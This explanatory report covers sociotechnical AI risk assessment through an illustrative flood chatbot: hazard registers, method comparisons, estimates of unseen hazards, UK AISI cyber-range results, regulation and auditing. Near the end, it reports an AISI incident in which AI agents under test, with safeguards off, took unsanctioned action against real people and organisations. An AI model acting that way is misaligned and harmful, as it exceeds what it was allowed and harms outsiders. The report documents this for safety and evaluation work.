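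*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes that every benchmark should state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and doesn't represent. It also recommends measuring how quickly evaluators discover categories of harm that nobody had catalogued, separately from how efficiently they search for known ones. Automated tools suit the search for known harms, but people outside the developers' circle are more likely to discover new categories.

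The flood team could track the number of new hazards mentioned during its interviews. If that number falls as the team interviews more drivers, it shows only that drivers have little left to add. For example, the first ten drivers might mention nine new hazards, the next ten three and the next ten none, and five shelter volunteers might then add six more.

### Where the 85.6% figure comes from

Writers on AI safety sometimes quote a finding that 85.6% of evaluations study capability, 5.3% human interaction and 9.1% systemic impact. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives these figures and lists as further reading *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, the DeepMind study that introduced these three layers of evaluation.

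DeepMind's post announcing the study, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), reverses the two smaller figures. Its chart description gives 9.1% for human interaction and 5.3% for systemic impact. This order is more likely to be right because the post comes from the people who did the counting, though a chart description can contain errors too. In either order, the two categories make up 14.4% of the evaluations, or about one in seven.

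This figure measures the share of known evaluations, so it can't show how the field divides its effort or whether the work is any good. The researchers and their reviewers gathered every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included papers and online reports that described an evaluation and applied it to a generative AI system, then coded each by layer, type of harm and type of output. People at an AI company may know more about benchmarks than about fieldwork by sociologists, which would inflate the share for capability. The count also gives a benchmark that runs in an hour the same weight as a year-long study of a hospital.

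Rauh and colleagues, from the same group, later searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documents systematically instead of relying on personal knowledge. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found that few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. The imbalance is therefore less likely to have come from what the first team happened to know. The second review is of little use for measuring change over time, because its search ended on 15 December 2023, two months after the first count.

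DeepMind's repository probably still missed some human interaction studies. Of the 21 in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, 11 came from the repository and the other 10 from the researchers' own knowledge and suggestions. Some of those 10 may have appeared too late for DeepMind's count or fallen outside its criteria. But if many qualified, the true share of human interaction studies in 2023 was higher than either version of the figure.

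The 2026 review by Yu and colleagues is newer, but it doesn't sort evaluations by layer. It also covers only benchmarks, so a surge in studies with people wouldn't appear in it. The 85.6% figure is best read as a 2023 baseline, not a description of the field today.

### Running different methods on one system

The second check is to analyse the same system with more than one method. In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three systems-safety methods to one scenario and got different kinds of findings from each. Researchers who applied STRIDE and HARMS to a smart speaker also found different threats with each method. By comparing the results, a team can see which hazards it would have missed with one method alone.

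Such comparisons can confuse the effect of a method with the effect of the person who uses it. In the study of image generators, for instance, one researcher led both the FMEA and the STPA. To separate the two effects, the city could ask two teams to use both methods on the flood chatbot. Suppose each analysis produces 30 hazards:

| Comparison | Found in both | Found in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
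| Same team, FMEA and STPA | 18 | 42 | 43% |
| Different teams, both using STPA | 17 | 43 | 40% |

In this illustrative result, changing the team altered the list of hazards about as much as changing the method, so the city would gain about as much from a second team as from a second method. If the two STPA teams had shared 25 hazards, their overlap would have been 25 ÷ 35, or 71%, and the choice of method would have mattered more than the choice of team. One team should start with FMEA and the other with STPA, so that neither method always benefits from ideas in the first analysis.

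Carlucci and colleagues regard variation between analysts as normal for qualitative methods, but they didn't measure it. Variation in lists of hazards is useful as long as the city keeps every hazard that appears on either list instead of averaging or voting.

The teams should still find out why their lists differ. If one team left the roads department outside the system's boundary, they can redraw the boundary. If one knew something about the river that the other didn't, they can share the information. If they disagree about whether a shop's lost trade counts as harm, they can ask the council to decide.

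Sorting the remaining gaps by what stands in the way of closing them can also help. Ziosi and colleagues divide open problems into those where experts lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but haven't done it. The flood team's failure to test the chatbot with deaf residents belongs in the last group, and a few phone calls could start to fix it. Experts have not yet agreed on how to predict a new model's behavior in a flood unlike any before, so the team should treat that gap as a standing uncertainty and keep the fallback ready.

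### Comparing predictions with later incidents

Before the flood season, the team dates its list of hazards and stops editing it. Afterwards, someone who didn't write the list compares it with what happened. Suppose there were 12 incidents. The list contains the right harm and cause for seven, the right harm but the wrong cause for two, and neither for the other three.

The team could report that it foresaw 9 of 12 incidents (75%) or, by a stricter count, 7 of 12 (58%). The stricter figure is more useful, because a team that expects notices to arrive late when the real problem is that they are misread will fix the wrong thing. Vague entries make the score meaningless. "The chatbot gives a wrong answer" would match almost any incident, so each entry should say who does what and in which circumstances.

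Twelve incidents are also too few for a precise score. If the team foresaw 9 of 12, its underlying rate could plausibly be from 47% to 91%. The three misses are probably more useful than the percentage. If all three involved residents who use screen readers, for example, the team would know to interview such residents next.

An assessment may be right about a hazard even if no incident followed. A barrier may have prevented the harm, or the hazard may cause harm only once in fifty years. Many incidents also go unreported, so a team could miss a hazard that causes harm and still get a perfect score.

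Something similar is possible for AI in general, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts both reported incidents and the risks in its repository by domain. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring both alongside governance documents. Researchers could use it to look for subdomains with many incidents but few repository entries, which existing frameworks may cover too little. However, the number of frameworks that include a risk doesn't measure how likely that risk is.

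### Estimating the hazards nobody found

The last check uses a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half of a second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose engineers find 40 hazards in the flood chatbot. Social scientists, working separately, find 30, and 20 of these are also on the engineers' list. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards. The engineers found 20 of the social scientists' 30, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the hazards, the total is:

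estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

This suggests that about ten hazards remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance means the total number of hazards could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The estimate also depends on who decides that two entries describe the same hazard. The engineers may have written "closure notice arrives late" and the social scientists "drivers act on old information". Counting these as one hazard or two changes the overlap:

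| Shared hazards | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 |

Two people should therefore match the lists separately, and the city should publish the range of results if they disagree.

**Shared blind spots make the estimate too low.** Suppose the chatbot has 90 hazards, of which 60 are visible to both teams. The engineers notice two-thirds of those 60 and the social scientists notice half. If the teams work independently, they find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, as before. Only a deaf resident or a night-shift nurse would notice the other 30 hazards, and neither team includes one. The formula still gives 60, because hazards that neither team can see don't affect the overlap.

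Obvious hazards also make the list look more complete than it is. Both teams will find the late closure notice, so their findings overlap more than they would if all hazards were equally hard to spot.

Using the same AI tool can create this problem too. Rauh and colleagues warn that when developers use AI systems built on the same base model to evaluate one another, the evaluations can amplify the model's blind spots. Suppose both teams ask one language model for ideas, and each adds the same ten hazards. Their lists now contain 50 and 40 hazards, with 30 in common, so the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 30, or about 67. The teams have found 60 of these, and their apparent coverage has risen from 83% to 90%. The ten additions may be useful, but the teams' agreement on them is not evidence of what else is missing.

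**Complementary expertise makes the estimate too high.** Suppose the chatbot has only 50 hazards, of which 20 involve only software, ten involve only people, and 20 involve both. The engineers find every hazard that involves software, and the social scientists find every one that involves people. Their lists again contain 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common. The formula gives a total of 60, so ten hazards appear to be missing, although the teams have found them all. With an overlap of only five, the estimate would be 240, even if no hazards existed beyond the 65 on the two lists.

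This is a serious problem for an assessment that brings in engineers and social scientists because they notice different things. The two errors can also occur together, and the city can't tell from the three numbers which is larger. It would get a better estimate from two teams, each with an engineer and a social scientist, that don't share their findings until both have finished. If the teams found 35 and 32 hazards, with 28 in common, they would have found 39 different hazards out of an estimated 40.

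Mixed teams reduce the error from complementary expertise but can still share blind spots. The city can look for these by asking for a third list from people unlike anyone on the first two teams. In the original example, the teams had found 50 of an estimated 60 hazards, so a fair new list of 12 should contain about 10 that they already knew. If a group of deaf residents lists 12 hazards and the teams had found only 6 of them, the estimate of 60 is probably too low. The city shouldn't calculate a new total from the residents' list, because it isn't a random sample either. It should start with the six new hazards, since one of them could matter more than the 50 the teams had already found.

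## Keeping a joint assessment up to date

Once the flood chatbot's two teams have listed more than 50 hazards, engineers have to test what social scientists found, and social scientists have to check whether the engineers' fixes work for residents. Both also have to notice when an old result no longer holds. Teams usually track this work in a risk register, a running list of hazards with the evidence, decisions and people responsible for each.

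### One hazard from interview to field check

In this illustrative case, a home carer tells a sociologist that she checks the chatbot before her first visit and sends a screenshot to thirty colleagues. Some of them look at it an hour later. Even if the chatbot stops calling a road open once the latest notice is thirty minutes old, the screenshot can still show that road as open.

The sociologist and the engineers first agree on a scenario. At 05:50 on a January morning, the chatbot's answer is that the underpass is open, based on a notice from 05:40. The carer forwards a screenshot of the answer, the underpass floods at 06:20, and a colleague reads the screenshot at 06:50. Without these details, the engineers might test how quickly the chatbot corrects its answer, which would not help a colleague reading a screenshot.

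| Field | Entry in the risk register |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A driver relies on a forwarded screenshot after the road has closed |
| Source | Interviews with ten carers, three of whom forward screenshots |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the answer page, by name |
| Assumption | People forward pictures more often than links |
| Confidence | Low, because all ten work for one employer |
| Test | Whether the screenshot shows the time of the notice |
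| Reopen if | The page layout, the language model or the group of users changes |

The owner is one person rather than a department, so that people know whom to ask about progress. The owner can close the entry only if the sociologist who brought the finding agrees that the fix deals with it.

At the handover, the engineer repeats the finding in his own words and says he plans to check that every answer includes a time. Every answer does, but the sociologist explains that the time is below the answer and carers crop it out of their screenshots. They agree instead to take 200 screenshots the way carers do, and find the time in only 58.

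The engineers then move the time to the start of the message, so it reads "Open at 05:40. Check again after 06:10." To repeat the field check, the sociologist shows 80 carers an hour-old screenshot, half of them in the old layout and half in the new one. Of the 40 carers who see the old layout, 10 say they would check again before driving, compared with 26 of the 40 who see the new one. But seven others in the new-layout group read the message as a promise that the road would stay open until 06:10.

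The design change caused that misreading, and no software test would have found it. The team tests the wording "Open at 05:40, but it may have flooded since" with new participants. So far carers have only said what they would do, so the entry stays open until interviews after the next minor flood show what they did.

### When the disciplines disagree

An engineer might object that the longer opening will make people stop reading before they reach the name of the road. The team needs a procedure for this that doesn't depend on who is more senior:

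1. Each side writes down its view and the result that would change its mind.
2. If a test could settle the question, the team runs it within two weeks.
3. If the question is about values, such as how many needless detours are worth one prevented injury, a named official outside the team decides.
4. Until then, one person chooses a temporary setting, and the register records both views.

The temporary setting shouldn't automatically be the one that withholds more information, since restrictions carry risks of their own.

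### What should trigger a reassessment

| Trigger | Example | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the language model | The fixed test questions, and entries that depend on how answers are worded |
| New tools | The chatbot gains the ability to send text alerts | The threat model and the diagram of who controls what |
| New users | A delivery company connects its drivers' app to the chatbot | Interviews and a field check with those drivers |
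| Incident | A driver follows an answer into the water | Every entry with the same cause, including those about shelters |
| Changed threat | Breaking into a network becomes cheap | Attacks that the team had dismissed as too difficult |

When something changes, the team can search the "reopen if" field for the affected entries instead of repeating the whole assessment. For example, it might have to reopen 19 of 56 entries for a new model but only 8 for a new group of drivers.

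Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop reached no consensus on how often to update risk models, but participants generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update. They also generally agreed that a fixed calendar alone would waste effort in quiet periods and be too slow in busy ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions fails. They would combine continuous automated checks with reviews after major events and occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

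The city needs all three because some changes happen gradually or without notice. Residents may come to trust the chatbot a little more with each flood, and an annual review would prompt someone to ask about this even if no single event did. A supplier may also change a model without telling its customers, so the team could run 40 fixed questions every night. If the chatbot usually gets 39 right and one night gets 33, somebody should phone the supplier.

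### Eight months of cyber tests

Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, have gone out of date quickly. Some of AISI's tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

| Date | Estimate or result |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The length of hacking tasks that AI can complete is doubling every 8 months |
| February 2026 | The doubling time is 4.7 months |
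| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | A newer version of the same model completes it in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Two OpenAI models break into Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run |

The first two rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also shows how far a forecast could miss. It estimates that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That length would grow to 45 minutes in a year with a doubling time of 8 months, or to 94 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months. A planner who relied on either trend would have been badly surprised by Mythos Preview, which later completed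 all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that those tasks take experts eight hours or more, though six tasks are a small sample and AISI had timed human experts on only some of them.

A new version of a model can matter as much as a new model. The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts could be chance, but Cooling Tower is stronger evidence because the earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it.

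In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI then built harder ranges. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and that two models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

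Twelve successes out of twelve make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to this network under the test conditions, and doesn't show how often the models would get into a typical organisation. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' systems, used no cloud services.

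Another evaluator, Irregular, found a large but less complete jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a changed "risk calculus for all organisations". *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, from fromIT, a firm that sells security services, reports the NCSC's view that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date.

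For the flood chatbot, this affects the risk from an intruder who rewrites official notices. The team had scored that attack at only 26 on the DREAD scale (10 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 2), largely because it was hard to carry out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. If an attacker could buy that much skill for so little, the team might raise the scores for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability, bringing the total to 39 (10 + 8 + 7 + 8 + 6). The intruder would then rank just above the false all-clear, which scored 38.

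The burglar can't get a version of these models without safeguards, so the team has some time. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, lagged the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. If the lag stayed at 6 to 10 months, anyone could download a comparable model by the summer or autumn of 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability, so the city should use this date to schedule another review, not as a forecast.

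### The Systemic AI Safety grants

AISI has also funded research that combines engineering and social science. Its Systemic AI Safety grants draw on sociotechnical research and on safety science from engineering, according to AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the programme started with £4 million, which was due to rise to £8.5 million. AISI ran it with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both public research funders.

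AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how AISI chose 20 grant winners from more than 300 applications by universities, businesses and non-profits. Over 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final selection. Each winner received up to £200,000 for a year's work, so 20 full grants would have used the entire initial £4 million.

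Several of the projects pair disciplines or organisations that rarely share a budget:

- Researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities studied the sociotechnical safety of AI in the public sector.
- The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, worked with the company Emlyn Square on AI in high-hazard environments.
- King's College London joined two robotics and maritime firms to study the skills that people need to work safely with AI-controlled machines.
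- Carl Macrae at Nottingham set out to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them.

The programme's projects are easier to identify than their results. AISI's announcement lists titles and project leads, but it dates from the start of the work. One probable output is the Alan Turing Institute's study of AI information threats in fifteen crises. Sam Stockwell and Ardi Janjeva, two of the three leads on a grant for research into AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, helped write it. The study led to specific recommendations for government, but it is weak evidence of what the other nineteen projects produced.

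A year is also short for this kind of research. If the carer's interview took place in autumn, the engineers might test screenshots in winter and change the page in spring. The first real flood with the new wording could come after the grant had ended. AISI described the awards as exploratory and planned to invite bids for more substantial projects. Those would suit a study that has to return to the same people.

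Germany's research ministry funds a similar effort, Systemic and Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence (SERI), for which the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis commissions studies. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) is one of SERI's reports. A single institute can more easily make related studies fit together, while twenty separate teams are more likely to try different ideas.

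### Why collaborations break down

Direct evidence on this is scarce. Nobody seems to have followed a group of joint AI assessments and compared those that failed with those that worked. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), from a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, blames the dominance of technology-centred approaches, but it makes an argument about the field and does not study failed teams.

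Reports from people who do this work suggest more specific causes. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that test results often don't fit the inputs a risk model needs. Rismani and colleagues found that it was unclear who had the authority to fix problems, and that one product team never saw the results from its own output filters.

All of these are failures at a handover, so the city can look for them in its register. Suppose that interviews produced 60 remarks about possible harm:

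| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Remarks from interviews | 60 |
| Turned into something testable | 24 |
| Tested | 15 |
| Led to a design change | 6 |
| Change checked with residents | 2 |

Some of these losses are harmless, since nine tests may have found no problem. The last step is the most worrying, because the team has made four changes without checking whether they help. The 36 remarks that never became testable also need review. If most came from one group, such as deaf residents, the engineers may not have understood what that group meant.

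### What the law requires

Four recent sets of rules require developers of the most advanced models to do parts of this work. The dates and duties below for the two newest, New York's and Illinois's, come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Rules | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's underlying duties since 2 August 2026 | Companies that sign it estimate and model systemic risks |
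| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

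Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the AI Act in some other way. The Code also requires signatories to update their report on a model after material changes to its abilities or use, or after a serious incident. These triggers are similar to those on the city's own list.

None of the duties in the table specifies how to calculate a risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it would be. They also say SB 53 largely leaves the details of method open. Two developers could therefore comply and still produce estimates that nobody can compare. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers shared software for evidence under the Code, which could make the records more alike even while experts disagree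 about method.

Illinois's annual audits can go out of date before the next one is due. An auditor who finished in April 2026 could have accurately reported that no model had beaten any of AISI's hardened networks. By December, four months before the next audit, a model had beaten one. Auditors also need a standard to audit against. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that a programme to accredit auditors and a body to oversee them still needed to be created.

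These rules apply to model developers, so they may bind the flood chatbot's supplier but not the city as its customer. Incident reports go to governments, and the city may never see them. The city should therefore write its own terms into the contract, such as two weeks' notice of a new model and a chance to run the test questions before the switch.

### Who should build the risk models, and who should check them

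Some workshop participants argued that developers should produce at least the basic risk model, and that outsiders should then check, challenge or extend it with their own information. Participants also warned clearly against letting one organisation help a developer with a risk model and later audit that model. To keep risk models up to date, participants wanted institutions that collect incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger reviews. Jackson and colleagues don't settle who should run or pay for such institutions.

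| | Assessment by the developer | Assessment by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sees training, internal use and unreleased versions | Usually sees what the developer agrees to show |
| Independence | Has a commercial reason to find the risk acceptable | Has more freedom, unless the developer chooses and pays the assessor |
| Confidentiality | Can keep dangerous details secret, and embarrassing ones too | Needs secure arrangements, and adds another place where things can go wrong |

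Developers will almost always know more about their models than outsiders do, which is the best argument for having them do the first assessment. OpenAI said its preliminary tests of an upcoming Astra model couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest level of concern in its safety policy. Nobody outside the company could have given that warning without access to the model. But with access, outsiders can do a great deal. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, which a member of the public couldn't have done.

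That access depends on goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a minister created AISI without legislation. If a developer refuses to let AISI test a model before release, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public. AISI has perhaps the best access of any outsider in Britain, and it could lose that access without voters finding out.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want other ways of paying auditors, because an auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. Their case for auditing is strong, but several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from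 more demand for audits.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much auditors took on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company says. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and covers the whole company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

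A detailed risk model for a cyberattack could help an attacker. Workshop participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main conclusions and trusted technical bodies get the details. Some also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a risk before anyone has a fix. Without that protection, developers and evaluators have a reason to keep quiet about alarming findings.

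Outside testing can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation. AI agents under test, with internet access and some safety filters off, had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI found the problem and published it, as it would want a developer to do. But giving more outsiders powerful models without safeguards increases the number of places where this could happen, so the assessment should also cover the assessor's own security.

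The city can't audit its supplier, but it can ask when any outside audit was done, which model version it covered, what level of assurance it gave and what assumptions its findings depend on. If the supplier has since replaced that version, the team should reopen the 19 register entries that depend on the model.
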